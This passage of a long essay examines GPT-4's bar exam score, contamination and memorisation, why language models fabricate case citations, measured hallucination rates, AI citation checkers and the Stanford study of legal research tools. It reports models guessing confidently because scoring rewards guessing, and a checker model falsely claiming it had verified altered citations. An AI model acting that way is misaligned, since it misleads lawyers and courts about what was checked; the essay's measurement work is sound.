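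The researchers had taken opposing positions on California's passing mark. Faigman had argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2017 that the state failed too many graduates, while Anderson and Muller warned against lowering the mark. Despite this disagreement, both sides found that people with better bar results did somewhat better later, and that bar results left most of the differences between lawyers unexplained.

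### From a score to fitness for legal work

People drew much bolder conclusions about GPT-4. Illinois Tech, where Katz teaches, announced the result of Katz and colleagues in March 2023 as proof that a program could "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". In Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper*, Katz called the bar exam an especially important test for AI because of the kind of skills it demonstrates. To get from the score to fitness for legal work, someone has to accept roughly the following:

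1. GPT-4 earned its marks as a good candidate does, by applying legal rules to unfamiliar facts.
2. Anyone who can do that can usually do the parts of the job that the exam omits, such as looking up a case, and knows when they have not done them.
3. Those abilities go together in language models as they do in people.
4. Whoever does the work has something to lose by doing it carelessly.

There is decent evidence that people who do well on the bar exam also tend to have practical legal skills. *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills* (Klein, 1983) studied 485 applicants who took both a bar exam and a two-day test of basic legal tasks, some of them oral, and found that the two measured similar but not identical skills. This is to be expected, since law students learn the rules and how to use a law library in the same three years. People also generally know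 that their memories are limited, and a new lawyer who writes down a volume and page number knows whether they looked it up.

Martínez notes in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* that people take the exam from memory, but GPT-4 had taken in so much text during training that it was effectively sitting an open-book exam. The comparison overstates GPT-4's access to that text, because it could not look up a passage during the exam as a student with an open book can.

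Remembering rules also matters more in the bar exam than in legal practice. The Nevada researchers cite an experiment in which 16 practising lawyers, all rated "super lawyers", took a simulated multiple-choice section. None passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest answers right. The experiment proves little on its own, because it was small and the lawyers had no reason to try hard. But it fits the common observation that experienced lawyers forget rules outside their field and look them up when a case requires it.

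### Whether GPT-4 had seen the questions

GPT-4 might have answered some exam questions from memory because they were in its training data. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described evidence of such memorization in programming. Another researcher had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a website that hosts coding contests, but none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from around September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. It regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the right contest, although it had no internet access.

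They also thought OpenAI's check for leaked exam questions was poor. OpenAI took three random strings of 50 characters from each question and searched the training data for an exact match. If a revision website had published the same question with different names and numbers, the search could have missed it.

The multiple-choice bar questions are more likely to have leaked into GPT-4's training data than the written ones, because the written questions date from ten months after that data ended. Leaks could explain why GPT-4 did so much better on the multiple choice, but it may also be better at choosing answers than at writing them. OpenAI's check found no leaked bar questions, so the second explanation seems more likely.

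Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil that even a check that found no contamination would not rule out memorisation, because memorisation is a matter of degree. Any two bar questions resemble each other more than either resembles a client's problem. A model that has read thousands of bar questions can answer a new one with fairly shallow reasoning, but then do worse on a client's problem that has no close precedent. They were writing about early 2023 models, and their point about shallow reasoning has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length. It was already uncertain at the time. They cited an exam question that the older ChatGPT got wrong after a few details were changed, but a reader replied that GPT-4 got the altered question right every time.

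### Uneven skills and missing consequences

GPT-4's results were also uneven in ways that would be strange in a person. Contracts and torts are both standard first-year law school subjects. Katz and colleagues found that in contracts, the right answer was among GPT-4's top two choices nearly 97% of the time. In torts, the right answer was missing from its top three on about one question in seven, which means GPT-4 had effectively ranked it last of the four.

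The gaps between exams were wider. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 scored no higher than the 22nd percentile on a school exam in English literature, despite its high marks on the bar. That difference would be surprising in a law graduate, but it shows that a model's strength in one kind of writing is not good evidence of its strength in another. GPT-4's bar essays were therefore a poor guide to how often it would invent a citation.

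The last step in the inference relies on lawyers facing consequences for their mistakes. Even a lazy lawyer has a reason to check a citation, because a false one can lose them money, clients or their licence. A language model has none of these to lose. Oranje asked who is responsible when an AI system gets something wrong, given that one company may own the data, another the platform and a third the app. Under Rule 11, whoever signs a court filing is responsible for it, so the threat of a sanction helps only if it persuades the signer to check the model's work.

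Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, worry that describing models in human terms could further blur responsibility by helping companies shift blame onto their products. They mention Character.AI, a chatbot company that was sued after the suicide of a 14-year-old and argued in its defence that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

### Tasks the exam leaves out

The more an exam omits, the more anyone using the score has to assume. GPT-4's bar exam omitted several things that lawyers do constantly.

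| Task | What candidates do in the exam |
|---|---|
| Find authority | Recall the rules, or read the cases and statutes in the Library |
| Cite it | Refer to Library cases, which may be fictional, without needing page numbers |
| Interview a client | Read the facts in a written File |
| Ask for missing facts | Work with the facts on the page, as there is nobody to ask |
| Decline to answer | Guess, because a blank earns nothing |

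To put the last row in numbers, suppose a candidate knows the answers to 135 of the 175 multiple-choice questions that count. If she guesses on the other 40, she can expect about ten more correct answers, for a total of 145. If she leaves them blank, she gets 135. The guesser gets the higher exam score, but in an office, a colleague who admits to not knowing 40 answers is far safer than one who gives 30 wrong answers with the same confidence as the rest.

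Critics complained about such omissions long before anyone gave the exam to a model. One, in AccessLex's *Bar Examinations and Bar Passage*, objects that states license people who have never learned to interview a client, negotiate or write an engagement letter (the agreement that sets out what a lawyer will do). *Building a Better Bar*, from the legal research institute IAALS, defines minimum competence as twelve "building blocks", which include dealing effectively with clients and seeing the "big picture" of their problems. It draws on 50 focus groups, according to Indisputably's *Important New Report on Essential Lawyering Skills*. If the exam is an incomplete test for people, it is much less complete for a model, which hasn't also spent three years in law school.

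### The case against human exams for AI

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in AI Snake Oil that professional exams overemphasise subject knowledge, which language models are good at, and neglect skills that are harder to test. They suggest comparing models with professionals who have internet access, since lawyers have it at their desks, but regard even that as the wrong question. They would rather researchers studied professionals who use AI in their work.

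Sühr and colleagues object to human tests on more general grounds. If someone straps a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, it may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Test designers choose and calibrate questions using people's answers, and Sühr and colleagues argue that the resulting scores lose their meaning when the test taker is a different kind of thing. They model the mark on a question as

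X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the hidden ability, λ is how strongly that ability affects the mark, α is a baseline for the question and ε is chance. A test has measurement invariance if any two test takers with the same ability have the same chances of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a gap between the groups' scores may come from the test. On a bar question, a candidate's mark might depend mainly on legal reasoning, and a model's on how often similar questions appeared in its training data. The same 75% would then mean different things.

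To check this, researchers would have to estimate λ separately for people and models. Sühr and colleagues do so for a personality questionnaire, not for the bar exam, so their argument raises a concern about legal questions without confirming it. The check also requires many test takers. The 18 runs by Katz and colleagues show how consistent GPT-4 was, but they all come from one model. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals, and it isn't obvious what population they represent.

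Comparing GPT-4 with law graduates by their bar exam scores requires evidence that the scores mean the same thing for models as for people. Predicting how well a model will do legal work requires less. If models with higher bar scores also wrote better briefs, a law firm could use the scores to choose between products, even if models and people reached their answers in completely different ways. To know whether they do, the firm would need data on the models' briefs, which the exam doesn't provide.

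Sühr and colleagues also say that giving models the bar exam encourages misplaced trust. As an example, they point to three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. But they offer no evidence that an exam score influenced these lawyers. A fluent answer with a realistic citation could have misled them just as well.

### What the exam did measure

The best argument for the exam is that it detected a large improvement. Katz and colleagues gave the same multiple-choice questions to a series of OpenAI models. A version of GPT-3, first released in 2020, got 34.2% right, GPT-3.5 averaged 45.1%, and GPT-4 got 75.7%. Three smaller models did no better than random guessing. In Martínez's experiments, changing the prompt moved GPT-4's accuracy by less than nine points, so prompt wording cannot account for the 30-point gain over GPT-3.5. Martínez himself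 calls the leap from GPT-3.5 "undoubtedly impressive" in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*.

Even Sühr and colleagues accept that tests can be good at ranking models. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image recognition tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. However, that stability seems to depend on the models having learned from the same data. People and GPT-4 did not, so an exam is better suited to comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 than with a law graduate.

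Not everyone involved treated the pass as a qualification. Pablo Arredondo, who co-wrote the paper with Katz, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 alone was not good enough for professional use. He described it as the first language model "smart enough" to power professional products, but said that it still needed a lawyer's oversight and was "not a robot lawyer". This view suited his company, Casetext, which sold such a product. His claim was still much easier to defend than the one made by his co-author's university, because he expected a lawyer to check the model's work.

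## How language models come to cite cases that do not exist

A language model can explain a legal rule correctly and then support it with a case that no court ever decided. This is much less odd in a model than in a person, because a person normally learns a rule and its leading case together, while a model's training text usually contains the rule far more often than the citation.

### Common rules and rare citations

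Suppose a user asks a model when a barge owner is negligent. Textbooks, lecture notes and judgments explain the formula from *Carroll Towing* in many different wordings, and any fair paraphrase will be right. But the citation has only one correct volume and page, and nothing about the dispute helps the model predict the volume or that the decision begins on page 169.

Models learn the citations of famous cases through repetition, but the citation of a trial court ruling that only two later opinions mention is rarely repeated. A model can still imitate the format and make some of the details consistent. For example, volume 159 of the *Federal Reporter*'s second series dates from the 1940s, so a model can choose a year that fits. Lawyers also put a citation after nearly every statement of law, so once a model has stated a rule, the most likely next text is a citation, even if the model hasn't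 reliably learned a suitable case from its training data. The case it invents then has a believable name, court and date.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the point about rare facts in mathematical form. They start with an easier task than writing, which is sorting true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of citations, half of them correct and half with random wrong page numbers. A model that cannot sort the pile will also make mistakes when it has to write a citation, since writing the right one means passing over all the wrong ones. For a base model, which has only learned to predict text, they prove that

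writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers and |E| the number of wrong ones. A question about a page number has hundreds of wrong answers and only two valid ones, the right page and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and ordinary training keeps it small.

No pattern can predict arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday or the page number in a case citation. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 200 of 1,000 citations in a sample are to cases that appear only once, the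 next citation has about a 20% chance of being to a case that is not in the sample.

Nobody outside the developers can calculate this figure for American case law, because it depends on the training data. The bound also applies only to base models. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

The Japanese bar exam results fit this account. As Choi and colleagues found, the models were wrong about precedents far more often than about laws. There are fewer laws, and textbooks repeat them more often. The models cited least in criminal procedure, which also had the highest share of false references, at 41%. Models that cite more freely also seem to make errors at a higher rate. Without help, o3 referred to laws and precedents 681 times and GPT-4o 103 times, and o3's error rate was three times as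 high.

### Why tests reward guessing

After the first stage of training, developers train models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination survives this stage because of how developers compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore earns more on average than "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

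They compare models to students who guess on multiple-choice exams. The multiple-choice half of the bar exam uses exactly this marking scheme, which is why the candidate who knew 135 answers could expect 145 marks by guessing at the other 40. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the test taker to answer only when more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The expected value of an answer is then

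p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

With t at 25%, each mistake loses a third of a mark. The candidate's ten lucky guesses gain ten marks and her thirty unlucky ones lose ten, so she ends up with 135 whether or not she guesses. With t at 90%, each mistake loses nine marks, and guessing brings her total down to −125. A judge's view of invented cases is much closer to the second scheme. India's engineering entrance exam has used penalties for wrong answers, and so did the American SAT in earlier years.

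The argument establishes that guessing is rewarded, but not how many invented citations result from it. It also doesn't establish that the bar exam is the cause, since there is no sign that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to raise its bar score. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, and a developer can reward "I don't know" in its own training however public leaderboards score that answer, though it would risk ranking lower on them.

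In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models guess about legal authority. The test used 5,314 passages from American judgments, each with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and models had to pick the missing holding from five options. In a second version, Demir added "none of these" as a sixth option and, in 1,670 items, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Demir tested six ordinary language models and four "decision models", a type released since September 2026 that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text.

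| Model | Correct on the original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev (decision model) | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |

Jev and GPT-6 Luna scored almost the same on the original test, but when the right answer was missing, GPT-6 Luna picked a wrong holding more than twice as often. A buyer who saw only the first column would not know about this difference. But Jev also rejected about a quarter of the items that did have a correct answer. Demir used mostly cheap models at low reasoning settings, so the best current models may do better.

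### GPT-4's knowledge of federal cases

Soon after GPT-4 passed the bar exam, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large test of what models had memorised about American cases. The study drew 5,000 decisions from each level of the federal courts (the trial courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court) and put more than 800,000 questions about them to four models. The GPT-4 version tested, gpt-4-1106-preview, was released after the one that took the exam.

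The questions covered 14 tasks. The easiest were saying whether a case existed and identifying the court that decided it, its citation and the opinion's author. Harder tasks were giving the outcome, a genuine quotation, a case that the opinion cited or the year a later court overruled the decision. The hardest were judging whether two cases agreed and stating a case's facts, history, central question or holding.

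The researchers could check answers to nine of the tasks against existing records. GPT-4 did best of the four models, answering 58% of these questions incorrectly, and Meta's Llama 2 did worst, at 88%. When asked whether two Supreme Court cases agreed, the models did about as well as random guessing.

The other five tasks had no ready-made answers to check against, so Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice and counted contradictions. This method misses any mistake a model makes both times. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later compared 300 of the models' statements of holdings with the real opinions. Their sample favoured answers that had passed the contradiction test, which made up 115 of the 300. Only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 of the 115 consistent answers were wrong.

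The often-quoted 58% is the rate at which GPT-4 gave wrong answers about real cases, such as naming the wrong judge, not the rate at which it invented cases. Every case in the main test was real. The sample was spread evenly over the years, so it contained many old decisions that lawyers seldom cite. Hardly any lawyer could have answered these questions from memory either, but a lawyer would have looked the case up or admitted not knowing. The models rarely declined to answer.

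The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on trial court cases. Within the Supreme Court, errors were most common for the oldest and newest decisions and fell sharply for the tenth of decisions most prominent in the citation network. Among the courts of appeals, the models did well on the circuits that include California and New York and badly on those in the middle of the country. This is the pattern one would expect if errors depend on how often people write about a case. The exception is the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which lawyers consider especially influential but on which the models did worst among the appeals courts.

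When the models were wrong, they often gave a familiar name. Llama 2 credited far too many opinions to Joseph Story, a famous nineteenth-century justice. The models also tended to confirm that a case existed even when the researchers had made it up, so asking a chatbot whether its own citation was real offered little protection. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was more overconfident than GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2.

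### Fabricated citations in eight ChatGPT models

To measure something closer to what a court receives, Liu and colleagues at Princeton collected filings with AI-generated false citations and reconstructed prompts that could have produced them. In one prompt, a plaintiff cannot afford the court fee, and a judge has recommended refusing her a waiver. The task is to write an objection that cites relevant cases. The researchers gave the same 92 prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users at some point.

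The researchers checked more than 8,000 case citations produced by the models in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a paid one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page. One model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, but the case at that reference is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The researchers did not count real cases that failed to support the argument, so the total error rate must be higher than the hallucination rate.

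About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The difference between those last two rates is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). It is good evidence against the common assumption that each new model will fabricate less than the last, though it doesn't establish an upward trend. The absolute rates are less certain, because the prompts came from cases in which AI had already gone wrong and may be harder than average.

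Newer models also wrote more citations per document and chose less famous cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had since been cited more than 500 times, while the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. A little-known case with similar facts can help a client more than a landmark, but it is harder to remember accurately and takes longer to check. Obscurity cannot fully explain GPT-5.1's errors, because the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and one of them produced the fewest false citations.

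### Measurements of later models

Later studies define errors differently, so their results can't be added directly to the Princeton series. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models 950 questions on law, medicine, research and programming, then asked follow-up questions in the same conversation. The legal set included bar exam questions. Outside programming, models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a claim counted as false if the source did not exist or did not support it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error rate of about 60% across the four fields without web search and 30% with it. These rates are far higher than GPT-5.1's 6.57% mainly because the test is much stricter.

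Web addresses are a close parallel to case citations because both can be checked to see whether they exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3% to 13% of the addresses cited by ten commercial systems had probably never existed. In a second test, GPT-5.1 gave 46 addresses per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, but GPT-5.1's were twice as likely to be broken. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of broken links fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had rejected.

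The most recent results come from *NitiBench+* (2026), which tested 33 models on Thai law and checked every section of a statute that they cited. The best models almost never invented a section, even from memory. Two small Nvidia models produced most of the citations to laws that did not exist. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented few or no citations, while some small models that rarely used the tool still invented around a fifth of theirs. These results may not carry over to American case law, which is a much larger body of text than Thai statutes. Search also does not guarantee a correct answer, and Demir notes that commercial legal research tools still hallucinate on some queries.

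All of these rates also depend on the database of real sources that researchers check citations against. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, a 2026 study, the measured hallucination rate on identical text fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1% after the researchers rebuilt their database from the same national registry, and the ranking of the four systems changed. The Princeton rates are less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers also searched Westlaw, which has many decisions that free databases lack.

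### The chance that a brief contains a false citation

A rate of one or two per cent sounds harmless, but a brief contains many citations and a single false one can lead to a sanction. If each citation is false with probability p, the chance that all n citations in a brief are real is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false citation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If citation errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has about a 22% chance of citing at least one nonexistent case at GPT-4o's best rate (1 − 0.9877²⁰). At GPT-5.1's rate, the chance is about 74% (1 − 0.9343²⁰).

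| Citations in the brief | Best GPT-4o release (1.23%) | GPT-5.1 (6.57%) | Early GPT-3.5 (about 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 49% | 94% |
| 20 | 22% | 74% | over 99% |
| 40 | 39% | 93% | over 99% |

These probabilities apply to a draft that no one has checked. For a 20-citation brief to have less than a 5% chance of containing at least one false citation, a model would need a false citation rate of about 0.26%, or one in 390.

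One false citation probably makes another more likely, although the formula assumes that errors are independent. A model trained on little text about a subject may invent several cases in the same brief, and a false case early in a draft can affect what the model writes next. Fan and colleagues found that early mistakes in a conversation led to more errors in later answers.

If false citations cluster, fewer briefs contain one, but those briefs contain more. Suppose all of GPT-5.1's false citations came from one brief in five, on obscure subjects. The rate within those briefs would be five times 6.57%, or about 33%. Nearly all of them would contain a false citation and the rest would contain none, so the chance that any given brief contained one would be about 20% instead of 74%. The average would stay at 1.3 false citations per brief, but the affected briefs would average between six and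 seven. A lawyer who spot-checked a few citations in an affected brief would have a good chance of noticing that something was wrong, whereas a spot check would miss many errors if they were scattered independently.

### Checking citations with software

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could catch false citations before a judge does. They identified five types of error in real filings, then planted examples in excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They added 300 statements of holdings from *Large Legal Fictions*, bringing the total to 1,300 excerpts, and tested the AI checkers on 390 of them.

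| Type of error | Planted example | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183, from a reporter that does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched case name | *Boone v. Vinson* at the reference for *Cinel v. Connick* | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | 830 F.3d at 511 instead of 514 | 53% | 4% |
| Misquotation | "carve-outs" changed to "exclusions" | 95% | 72% |
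| Misrepresented content | A holding reworded so that its meaning changes | 83% | 66% |

GPT-5 worked as an agent, meaning that it could take a series of actions on its own. It searched CourtListener and the web, opened opinions and kept a record of which citations it had verified, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. It found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), compared with 58.2% when it had no tools. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were really wrong (its precision). The usual combined measure, F1, is

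2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 55.0%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, raised far fewer false alarms. Its precision was 76.1% and its recall 62.8%, for an F1 of 68.8%.

GPT-5 is the better checker for a lawyer who must not miss an invented case, even though Claude Code has the higher F1 score. GPT-5 raises about three false alarms for every two real errors. The proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in practice, because the researchers planted errors in half of the brief excerpts, and errors are less common in real briefs.

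Some failures come from poor access to the law. Free databases often lack the printed reporters' page numbers, which makes a wrong page number very hard to detect. They also lack some decisions. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false. GPT-5 looked elsewhere more often and flagged only 25%.

A model used to check citations can also give a false explanation for its verdict. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives examples of GPT-5 approving citations with deliberately altered page numbers. For the Supreme Court case *SEC v. Chenery*, it accepted page 457 instead of 462 and wrote that the cited text contained the exact words in question. A lawyer reading that explanation would reasonably assume the check had been done properly.

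Using two different models can reduce errors. In Demir's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, the rate fell to 9.4%, but a person would have had to review 12.7% of items unnecessarily, up from 3.0%. The extra review is probably worthwhile for a lawyer facing a possible sanction.

In the old appeal briefs, GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that the researchers had not planted. One lawyer had typed 624 F.3d instead of 642 F.3d, and another had misspelled *Fuentes v. Shevin*. A wrong volume number or a garbled name is therefore not enough to show that a lawyer used AI.

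## How accurate legal research tools are

Legal research tools look up the law before the model writes about it, which should prevent most invented cases. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate the US market. In 2023 Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, which made CoCounsel, for $650 million. All three companies made bold promises about accuracy. Casetext wrote that CoCounsel "does not make up facts", and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found no published evidence for such claims, so they tested three of the tools.

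### Where a research tool can fail

Errors can enter when the tool writes its search query, searches the database, selects passages, drafts the answer or links the citations.

One of the Stanford team's questions was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit against an airline over a fatal plane crash. A lawyer would recognise this as a negligence problem and search for material on negligence. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, returned material on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases, probably because it had not identified the legal issue before writing its query. Some systems have a model analyse the question first and add search terms, but this can introduce errors. In *LexPath* (2026), an experimental system that does this, the model can add references to statutes that are out of date or do not exist. The system limits the effect of these errors by keeping the user's own words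 in the query.

Many tools search by meaning as well as by keyword. They convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, and look for the closest matches. But similar wording is a poor guide to legal relevance. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about the unrelated term "moral turpitude". When they asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure order by someone else that used the word "judge" nine times and had a plaintiff named William Luther.

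*StrucChunk* (2026) argues that if the search misses the relevant provision, no model can produce a correct answer. That is slightly too strong, because a model may reproduce the rule from its training. It will then attribute the rule to whatever the search found.

The tool must also choose which passages to give the model. Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in tax court. Users can see which documents the tool retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so the researchers could not tell whether the passages lacked the key information or the model ignored it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) suggests that simply supplying more passages can make drafting harder, because the model has to find the right evidence among more distractions.

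The model may misread a case even when the right one is in its input. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite. In another answer, the tool credited a court with recognising players' rights over what they made in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner.

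Finally, citations can mislead. Lexis+ AI stated a rule about vehicle searches from a case called *Arturo D.* but linked it to *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled *Arturo D.* Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without any citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after drafting and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law, which would have made the statements most likely to be wrong the hardest to check.

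If each of the five stages worked 95% of the time, and failures were independent, all five would work for only 77% of answers (0.95⁵).

### Why a real citation is not enough

LexisNexis limited its promise to *linked* citations. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, said in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that users can click a link to review the source, and that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation. Links are a useful safeguard against invented cases, but they show only that the source exists. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would meet that promise.

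Before their main test, researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the legal standard for abortion restrictions. It gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and linked to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. *Reynolds* is real, no court had overturned it, and a symbol beside it indicated that later courts had treated it favourably. But *Reynolds* only described *Casey*, so a lawyer could not have learned from the link or the symbol that the standard was no longer law.

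A public defender describes the same problem in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). When asked about temporary insanity in Missouri, a tool might give a plausible account of a split between courts and cite a case that does not support it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that retrieval has changed the typical error from an invented source to a real one that is out of date or incomplete.

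*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging each important claim by whether the authority cited for it supports it for the relevant place, date, court and stage of the case. Lawyers do much the same when they read a case before citing it.

### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues published their questions in a public registry on 22 March 2024, before running them, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing questions the tools had failed. (They had already tried one of the questions, and disclosed it.) There were 202:

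- 80 general research questions, including 20 from a bar exam course with the answer options removed
- 70 about a particular jurisdiction or changing law, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels
- 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

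The researchers marked the answers by hand. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its key points. It counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support a key point. A fourth marker independently checked 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 41, a good rate of agreement for this kind of legal work.

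| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | about 19% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | just over 17% |
| Average length in words | 219 | 350 | 175 |
| *Causes of the hallucinations* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

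An error could have more than one cause, so the last three rows do not add up to 100%. They suggest that LexisNexis's tool mainly needed better search, while Westlaw's often found useful material but misread it.

The gap between 17% and 33% is too large to put down to chance. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

which gives about five points either way for Lexis+ AI and six or seven for Westlaw. Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw did worse partly because longer answers have more room for mistakes. A rough calculation supports that, but only in part. Leaving out incomplete answers, 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 44% of Westlaw's were hallucinated. If Lexis+ AI had made errors at the same rate per word in answers as long as Westlaw's, its figure would have been about 31%. Length therefore explains a little less than half of the gap.

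The researchers also asked GPT-4 the same questions without access to a legal database. It hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so retrieval did help. But they had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably encouraged it to guess. When Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI gave direct answers, those answers were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

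Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, the model that had passed the bar exam a year earlier. Hallucinations were still common on the general research questions, including those from bar exam practice. All three tools did comparatively well on questions with false premises. For example, when a question relied on an outdated time limit for whistleblower claims, Lexis+ AI corrected the limit and cited the amended statute.

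### The wrong product and the rerun

The first version of the study, in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches how-to guides and checklists written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers rather than cases and statutes. It left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which critics called unfair. In the preprint's most striking example, the researchers asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the case that legalised same-sex marriage. She did not dissent, but according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), Ask Practical Law AI attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright. Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, put the same question to the Westlaw tool and got the right answer.

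Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawNext that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. According to 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools*, the company had not released it to any academic institution, so the refusal was not aimed at Stanford. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching cases and statutes. That complaint was fair, although the company's marketing for the tool had promised lawyers "accurate answers" across all major practice areas.

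The critics were right that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they ran their questions on it in late May. It gave more than twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also nearly twice as many hallucinated ones.

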